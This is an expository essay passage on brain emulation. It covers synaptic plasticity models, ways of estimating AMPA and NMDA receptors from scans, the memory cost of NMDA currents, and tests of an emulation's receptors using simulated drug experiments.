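Chindemi and colleagues (2022) adapted Graupner and Brunel's rule to detailed model neurons in *A calcium-based plasticity model for predicting long-term potentiation and depression in the neocortex*. They calculated how much calcium enters each dendritic spine (the small bump that holds a synapse) through NMDA receptors and voltage-dependent calcium channels. They gave each synapse its own two thresholds, based on how much calcium enters when only the sending neuron fires and when only the receiving neuron does.

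In the model built by Chindemi and colleagues, a single set of parameters reproduced the results of the available experiments on several types of connection between pyramidal cells, so builders may not need a separate plasticity rule for each type. The differences in plasticity between types came from the shape of the dendrites, the position of the synapses and the way each synapse transmits, much of which a scan might recover. When the surrounding calcium was lowered to the level found in a living brain, the model predicted qualitatively different plasticity from that seen in slices. A builder who fits the rule only to slice data may therefore get the wrong kind of learning.

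Ecker and colleagues later put this rule into a model of rat touch cortex with about 212,000 neurons, in *Assemblies, synapse clustering, and network topology interact with plasticity to explain structure-function relationships of the cortical connectome*. They simulated about ten minutes of activity while repeatedly presenting a set of stimuli. Only a small share of the synapses changed much, mainly those between groups of neurons that fired together and those close to one another on a dendrite. Firing rates stayed stable without a separate stabilizing mechanism. That is encouraging, but a drift too slow to show in ten minutes could still do damage over a day, which is 144 times as long.

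The main computational burden of plasticity is that the computer has to track every synapse separately, as it does with saturation, because each synapse has its own calcium, efficacy and thresholds. If each of the 212,000 neurons receives 1,500 plastic synapses, and each synapse needs four extra four-byte numbers, the total is about 5 gigabytes. That is easy to store, but calcium values change within milliseconds, so the computer has to keep updating more than 300 million of them. Human V1 has well over a thousand times as many synapses.

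A rule based only on spike timing takes much less computation. The simulation can store one fading trace of recent firing for each neuron and update a synapse only when a spike arrives. The rule doesn't require NMDA receptors, but it leaves out the local depolarization that made neighboring synapses change together in Ecker's model.

Another way to save computation is to run the emulation with frozen weights during the day, record its spikes, and calculate the synaptic changes overnight. The emulation would wake up with roughly what it should have learned, but it couldn't use the morning's learning that afternoon. If plasticity is a consequence of experience, the emulation would lose some learning but no experience. On the other two views, it would consciously see nothing all day, and the overnight changes would be based on activity it never experienced.

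## Measuring receptors in a brain and checking the finished emulation

A builder who gives her emulation both AMPA and NMDA currents needs to know, for the particular brain she is copying, how much of each current every synapse passes, how fast the NMDA current decays, and which cells have the receptors. No existing method measures all of this across a whole visual area, so she will have to infer most of it. She will then have to test whether the finished emulation depends on its receptors in the way a real brain does.

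### What electron microscopy leaves out

Detailed wiring diagrams mostly come from electron microscopy. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, published the largest one for visual cortex, known as the MICrONS dataset. They recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in one mouse as it watched videos, then cut roughly a cubic millimeter of the same cortex into almost 28,000 slices and imaged them at a resolution of about 4 nanometers. Their software detected 524 million synapses. In samples that people checked by hand, it found 89% of the real synapses, and 96% of its detections were correct.

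Electron microscopy images show where a synapse is, how large it is and which dendrite it sits on, but not which receptors it contains. The stain darkens the whole postsynaptic density, so a synapse full of AMPA receptors looks much like one that also has many NMDA receptors. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, count receptor types among the details that electron microscopy barely captures.

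The builder could instead assign receptors by pathway, for example by giving feedback synapses a larger share of NMDA receptors. The MICrONS volume covers V1 and three higher visual areas, so it contains feedback axons. But she can identify a feedback synapse only by tracing its axon back to a cell body in a higher area, and axons are the hardest part of a neuron to trace automatically. By September 2024, people had corrected the axon tracings of 1,433 of about 84,000 neurons, and had not followed all of those axons to their ends.

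### Estimating receptors from the size of a synapse

Larger synapses have room for more receptors, so size might work as a substitute for counting receptors directly. For *Layer-specific distribution and expression pattern of AMPA- and NMDA-type glutamate receptors* (2022), Rollenhagen, Anstötz and colleagues tested this in the touch cortex of adult rats. They froze the tissue, split it along its membranes and coated the exposed surfaces with carbon and platinum. They then dissolved the tissue and used antibodies carrying gold particles to label the receptors that had stuck to the coating.

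They counted the gold at 1,429 synapses in layers 4 and 5. Within each class of synapse, size accounted for 73% to 86% of the variation in the count, for both receptors. Synapse size is visible in electron microscopy, so this helps anyone estimating receptor numbers from those images. But the ratio of AMPA to NMDA gold differed between classes. It was about 1.5 on dendritic spines in both layers, 1.0 on dendritic shafts in layer 5, and 0.7 on shafts in layer 4. A single rule for converting size into receptor counts would miss this twofold difference.

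Each antibody may label a different proportion of its receptors, so comparing the ratios between synapse classes is more reliable than relying on any single ratio. Because Rollenhagen and colleagues counted AMPA receptors at one set of synapses and NMDA receptors at another, their averages can't show how much the ratio varies among synapses of the same class. They sorted synapses by layer and by whether they were on a spine or shaft, but didn't record where the axon came from, so the data don't show whether feedback synapses are enriched in NMDA receptors.

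Other measurements cast doubt on the link between synapse size and the amount of NMDA receptor. *ORANGE*, a paper on a gene-editing method for attaching fluorescent tags to proteins, found almost no correlation in cultured neurons between the amount of NMDA receptor and the amount of a scaffold protein that increases with synapse size (*R*² = 0.04). It cites estimates of only 10 to 20 NMDA receptors per synapse, regardless of size. *Synaptic and cellular changes induced by the schizophrenia susceptibility gene G72* found a moderate correlation in mice (0.385), where a 33% larger synapse had about 22% more NMDA receptors.

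These results would lead a builder to treat the same synapse differently. Suppose a synapse has twice the average size and twice the average AMPA current.

| Assumed relation between size and NMDA receptors | NMDA current, relative to average | NMDA/AMPA ratio, relative to average |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 2 | 1 |
| As in the G72 mice, extended to a doubling | About 1.6 | About 0.8 |
| None | 1 | 0.5 |

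Whether NMDA current is assumed to scale with synapse size matters most for pathways whose synapses are unusually large or small. If feedback reaches a neuron through 100 small synapses and feedforward input reaches it through 50 synapses twice as large, the proportional rule gives both pathways the same NMDA current, but feedback gets twice as much if size makes no difference.

Errors at individual synapses probably matter less. Suppose a synapse has 10 NMDA receptors and glutamate opens each one with a probability of 30%. On average 3 open, but the number typically varies by about 1.4 from one release to the next, so the real synapse is unreliable too. When 100 such synapses are active together, 300 receptors open, give or take about 14. Random miscounts average out in the same way, but a consistent bias does not. If the builder gives every feedback synapse 20% too few receptors, the total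 falls by 20% however many synapses are active, which in this example means from 300 to 240. She can therefore tolerate quite poor data about single synapses if she has a good average for each pathway and cell type.

Even counting receptors directly leaves wide uncertainty about single synapses. *Asynchronous release sites align with NMDA receptors in mouse hippocampal synapses* reports medians of 16 labeled AMPA receptors and 10 labeled NMDA receptors per synapse, but counts of both ranged from 0 to more than 50. Some synapses with a count of zero may have receptors that the label missed.

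### Measuring receptors directly

Autoradiography, the method that provided receptor counts for the 40-area model, covers large areas but gives only averages. Saito, Rapan and colleagues (2026), in *Receptor architecture of the macaque lateral geniculate nucleus*, used it to measure 15 receptor types in the visual relay of the thalamus and in each layer of V1 in three macaque brains. They found roughly equal NMDA densities in the two parts of layer 4C, where most thalamic axons end, but higher AMPA density in the lower part. The NMDA/AMPA ratio must therefore differ between the two parts, although both receive mainly feedforward input. A builder who assumed one ratio for all feedforward synapses in V1 might be wrong.

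A layer's average also depends on how many synapses the layer contains, and Saito and colleagues caution that receptor density doesn't track synapse density in every region. The method uses frozen sections 20 micrometers thick, which are far too thick for tracing fine axons, and each section shows only one receptor type. The builder would therefore have to take these averages from other brains.

Gene expression can indicate what kinds of receptors a type of cell has. If a class of inhibitory neuron strongly expresses the gene for GluN2B, its NMDA currents probably decay slowly. But researchers usually have to destroy a cell to measure its gene expression, so the builder would need to match the neurons in her scan to types in a separate atlas. Bae and colleagues describe a proof of concept in which they used shape to match Martinotti cells, a kind of inhibitory neuron. They call linking wiring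 to gene expression in this way a first step.

Gene expression also can't show whether enrichment or depolarization explains the monkey drug results. Feedforward and feedback axons often contact the same neuron. The neuron's gene activity may indicate how many NMDA receptors it makes in total, but not whether it puts more of them at its feedback synapses.

The most promising approach is to label receptors in the same tissue that supplies the wiring. Expansion microscopy makes this possible by embedding tissue in a gel that swells in water, pulling the tissue's contents apart until an ordinary light microscope can see details that were previously too small. Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues (2025), in *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue*, expanded mouse cortex about 16-fold, which gave an effective resolution of about 20 nanometers across the image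 and 50 in depth. People who traced 37 stretches of axon in the expanded tissue traced all but one correctly. The researchers could also locate particular proteins at the traced synapses, such as bassoon on the sending side and SHANK2 on the receiving side.

Those two proteins mark a synapse but don't carry its current. Kang, Schroeder and colleagues (2024) came closer to what the builder needs in *Multiplexed expansion revealing for imaging multiprotein nanostructures in healthy and diseased brain*. They repeatedly stained expanded tissue, imaged it and washed out the antibodies, which let them map more than 20 proteins in one specimen, including several AMPA receptor subunits. With the most careful version of the procedure, images from different rounds lined up to within about 25 nanometers, much less than the width of a typical synapse.

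Staining brightness is still a poor measure of receptor number. Kang and colleagues don't claim that the same protein stains equally brightly in each round. If AMPA receptors look twice as bright as NMDA receptors, the tissue may have more of them, or their antibody may bind better. The builder could calibrate the stains on a few pathways where electrical recordings from slices give the NMDA/AMPA ratio, then apply the calibration elsewhere. Mapping subunits should be possible in principle, since *Trans-synaptic molecular context of NMDA receptor nanodomains* mapped GluN2A inside single synapses by locating individual labeled molecules.

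| Method | Finest detail | Coverage | What it shows about receptors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy | About 4 nm | About 1 mm³ of mouse cortex | Nothing directly; synapse size is a clue |
| Gold labeling | Single synapses | 1,429 synapses | Relative numbers of AMPA or NMDA receptors |
| Autoradiography | Cortical layers | Many areas of a monkey brain | Average density of each type |
| Gene expression | Single cells | Atlases of whole mouse brains | Which subunits a type of cell makes |
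| Expansion with wiring | About 20 nm | About 0.001 mm³ of mouse cortex | Any protein with a suitable antibody |
| Expansion with repeated staining | About 20 nm | Small fields of view | Many proteins at one synapse |

Expansion microscopy has imaged much smaller volumes than electron microscopy, but it may soon narrow the gap. Tavakoli and colleagues imaged their volume in 6.5 hours. At that rate, one microscope would take about 285 days to image a cubic millimeter, whereas five electron microscopes took about six months to image the MICrONS volume. Collins, Huffman and Koene (2025) compared both approaches in *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* and think that wiring diagrams of whole mouse brains could soon be feasible, but that human ones are further off.

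Until then, a builder will have to combine methods. She could estimate each AMPA strength from the size of the synapse, multiply it by an NMDA/AMPA ratio for that pathway and type of receiving cell, and choose a decay time from the cell's gene expression. She would need only a short table of ratios, rather than a ratio measured at every synapse. But the table would describe typical brains, so the emulation would lose whatever was unusual about this person's receptors.

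### Synapses in current large models

Large simulations already use rules like this. In 2015, the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland published a model of about 31,000 neurons in rat touch cortex. It was later developed into the larger model that Ecker and colleagues used to test plasticity. Excitatory synapses in these models have separate AMPA and NMDA currents, and the NMDA current includes the magnesium block. The modelers took synaptic properties from recordings of a limited number of connections and extended them by rule to the rest.

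The Allen Institute's 2020 model of mouse V1, which has about 230,000 neurons, is simpler. Each excitatory connection has one brief time course and no separate NMDA current. The model gets its input from a simulated thalamus and a general background, and it has no higher visual areas to send feedback. These omissions are reasonable in a model designed to reproduce ordinary visual responses such as orientation tuning, but nobody could use it unchanged to study figure-ground modulation.

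In 2025, a team led by Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute and Tadashi Yamazaki simulated an entire mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The model has almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions, according to the University of Electro-Communications (2025). It divides each neuron into many compartments and tracks the flow of ions and the voltage in each, according to the Allen Institute's *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations*, which describes a simulation of the cortex at rest.

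A model with detailed neurons can still have unrealistic synapses. Arkhipov told GeekWire that running a model on a supercomputer "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate", and that the achievement was showing that the simulation is technically feasible. He said that making such models realistic will take much more experimental data. A whole-cortex model does include the higher areas that send feedback to V1, so this kind of model could eventually support the right experiment.

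Models of the fruit fly brain have achieved the most with simple synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) used the fly's wiring diagram to simulate more than 125,000 neurons, each of which adds up its inputs and fires when the total reaches a threshold. They set each connection's strength by its number of synapses and used its likely transmitter to decide whether it was excitatory or inhibitory. The model correctly predicted which neurons take part in feeding and grooming.

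That success shows how much wiring alone can explain, but it doesn't show that a monkey's V1 could work without NMDA receptors. Fast excitation in the fly brain mainly uses acetylcholine, and the model treats glutamate as inhibitory. The predictions also concern pathways from sensation to movement, which don't need feedback to build up a slow enhancement.

Zanichelli and colleagues describe the question of which biological details an emulation needs as central and unresolved, and they recommend answering it first in worms, flies and larval zebrafish. Zebrafish are the best of the three for studying NMDA receptors because they are vertebrates and use glutamate for fast excitation. Researchers can already record from about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain. But zebrafish have no cortex, so a result in them might not hold for V1.

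Zanichelli and colleagues propose grading models on connectivity, the proportion of neurons included, cell types, plasticity, the detail of each neuron, neuromodulation and time resolution. Receptors have no clear place in these seven scales, so a model could in principle score highly on all of them without separate AMPA and NMDA currents. A builder who follows Lamme therefore can't rely on a high score to show that a model has the receptor detail it needs for consciousness, which Zanichelli and colleagues deliberately leave out of their standards.

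### The memory that NMDA currents need

Modelers sometimes leave receptor types out to save memory. A human brain has very roughly 10¹⁴ synapses. If the computer stores the fading NMDA signal of each one as a 4-byte number, it needs

10¹⁴ × 4 bytes = 4 × 10¹⁴ bytes = 400 terabytes.

Zanichelli and colleagues cite 288 gigabytes as the most memory on a single graphics chip, so these numbers alone would fill about 1,400 chips. Storing such numbers for the Fugaku model's 26 billion synapses would take only 104 gigabytes.

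The computer can avoid most of this by letting synapses share a number. Between spikes, each synapse's signal *s* decays at a rate proportional to its size, d*s*/d*t* = −*s*/*τ*. If all the NMDA synapses on a dendritic compartment have the same decay time *τ*, the sum of their signals, each weighted by its synapse's strength, obeys the same equation:

d*S*/d*t* = −*S*/*τ*

When a spike arrives at a synapse of strength *g*, the computer adds *g* to *S*. It then multiplies *S* by the unblocked fraction *B*(*V*) and the driving force to get the total current. Storing *S* for every compartment takes about 5.5 terabytes, given 86 billion neurons with 16 compartments each, the number in Pastorelli and colleagues' extended neuron. Using separate decay times for GluN2A and GluN2B doubles that to 11 terabytes.

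Even an emulation with generic connections must store a strength for every synapse, which takes another 400 terabytes at the same precision. Adding NMDA sums increases total memory by about 1% to 3% if each NMDA strength is a fixed multiple of the AMPA strength for that pathway and cell type. Setting each NMDA strength independently takes a further 400 terabytes. Saving memory is therefore a reason to assign receptors by rule, but a poor reason to leave out NMDA currents.

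The shortcut requires ignoring saturation. Suppose each spike opens half of a synapse's closed NMDA channels. Five quick spikes from one axon then open 97% of the channels at its synapse. If five axons fire once each, they open half the channels at five synapses, which is equivalent to opening every channel at 2.5 synapses. The shared sum is 2.5 in both cases, so it makes the burst more than two and a half times too strong. If feedback neurons in higher areas tend to fire in bursts, the emulation will exaggerate their influence.

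The shared sum also gives every synapse on a compartment the same voltage, although a real spine can become more depolarized than the dendrite around it, which would lift its magnesium block earlier. The sum doesn't record how much each synapse contributed, so if a plasticity rule needs the calcium at each synapse, the emulation has to store separate values for it. For late activity over a few hundred milliseconds, the exaggerated bursts are probably the most serious of these problems. The builder can measure the exaggeration by simulating a small patch of cortex with and without the shared sum.

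### Giving the emulation a drug

Many combinations of receptors and strengths could make an emulation of a monkey's visual cortex respond normally to textured figures. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that passive recordings are often not enough to determine a model's settings, and they want tests to include responses to controlled disturbances. The drug experiments in monkey V1 suit this well because the builder can reproduce them in the emulation by reducing one conductance at a time.

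She first fits the emulation to drug-free recordings and then keeps its settings fixed. She shows it a texture that belongs to a figure on some trials and to the background on others. She measures the early response, up to about 100 milliseconds, and the late figure-ground modulation. Then she repeats the trials with AMPA conductances reduced, with all NMDA conductances reduced, and with only the GluN2B part reduced. In the monkeys, the AMPA blocker CNQX lowered the visual response but left the modulation intact, while both NMDA blockers weakened the modulation.

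Unlike the removal criterion, this test doesn't allow her to refit the emulation after each change, because the monkeys' brains couldn't retune themselves while the drug was working.

The reduction has to be local, as the injections in the monkeys were. If the builder reduces AMPA conductances everywhere, the feedforward sweep won't reach the higher areas, no feedback will return, and the modulation will disappear even in a perfect emulation. She should also make the reduction weaker with distance from the border of layers 4 and 5, where the drugs entered. Otherwise she might block AMPA receptors at feedback synapses near the surface that CNQX barely reached.

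Nobody knows exactly what fraction of the receptors each drug blocked, so the builder can use one measurement to set the simulated dose and the other to test the emulation. For CNQX, she lowers the AMPA conductances until the visual response falls by as much as it did in the monkeys, then checks whether the modulation survives. This works less well for APV, because the response fell only slightly and many doses would fit. She can instead try a range of APV doses and check whether any weakens the modulation enough without lowering the response too much.

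She should also keep the drug results out of the original fitting. If she had adjusted the receptors until APV weakened the modulation, she would learn nothing new from seeing the same result.

### How three errors would show

If the builder mistakenly gave NMDA currents to the feedforward synapses and only AMPA currents to the feedback ones, her simulated APV would reduce the visual response more than it should. The modulation might survive APV, because feedback could still reach V1 neurons through AMPA receptors, but CNQX would weaken it wherever the drug reached feedback synapses. This is nearly the reverse of the monkey results, so the test should reveal the error. The test could miss a subtler mistake in the receptor mix at feedback synapses, because if local synapses in V1 amplify the feedback, APV will weaken the modulation whatever that mix is.

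The basic test would probably not detect that an emulation lacks the magnesium block. An emulation with a slow current at feedback synapses but no voltage dependence could lose its modulation under APV and keep most of its early response, as the monkeys did. To expose the error, the builder has to compare weak and strong responses in the same neurons. The magnesium block makes APV reduce a neuron's response more when the neuron is already active. Without the block, APV should reduce weak and strong responses more similarly, as CNQX did in monkey prefrontal cortex. Researchers haven't published that comparison for V1, so they would have to make it in real monkeys before the builder could use it.

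The builder can also check the emulation by setting magnesium to zero in her simulation of a slice of cortex. When researchers remove magnesium from the fluid around a real slice, NMDA receptors pass current even in resting neurons, and the slice becomes overexcited. If the simulated slice behaves the same with and without magnesium, the emulation lacks the magnesium block.

If the builder left NMDA receptors out of inhibitory cells, simulating the GluN2B blocker ifenprodil would reveal the omission. The drug made V1 neurons respond more strongly in the monkeys, but in an emulation where only excitatory cells have NMDA receptors, blocking some of them removes excitation and should lower firing. That emulation would also be a poor tool for explaining why memantine improved decoding in people. Nobody has confirmed why ifenprodil raised firing, so if the emulation fails this test, the builder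 should check the inhibitory cells first without assuming that they are the cause.

These errors can also cancel out. If inhibitory cells have too little NMDA current, a simulated NMDA block lowers firing too much, but too much AMPA current elsewhere could offset that. Testing several doses, and also blocking both receptor types at once, would make such an accidental match less likely.

The builder of a human brain emulation has no comparable data. She could validate her method on a monkey and then apply the same rules to the human scan, but the human emulation would not itself have passed the test. The drug studies in volunteers provide only a weaker check.

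### What passing would leave open

If an emulation passed, its late activity would depend on its simulated receptors much as a monkey's depends on real ones. This would be strong evidence that the builder had copied part of the mechanism as well as its output. It wouldn't settle whether the emulation sees anything, which the drug experiments didn't measure even in the monkeys.

Like the removal criterion, the drug test relies on Lamme's theory to link late activity to experience. The emulation could pass the test without experiencing anything if the theory is false, if the receptor reading is true, or if the plasticity reading is true and the emulation's connection strengths are frozen.

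Failing the drug test wouldn't prove that experience is absent either. An emulation with generic connections would fail simply because it has no NMDA conductance to reduce. If its refitted loops of fast synapses still enhance the whole figure at the right time and keep doing so for difficult images, the builder has no reason under the organization reading to deny that it sees. The failure would correctly show that the emulation works differently from the monkey's brain.
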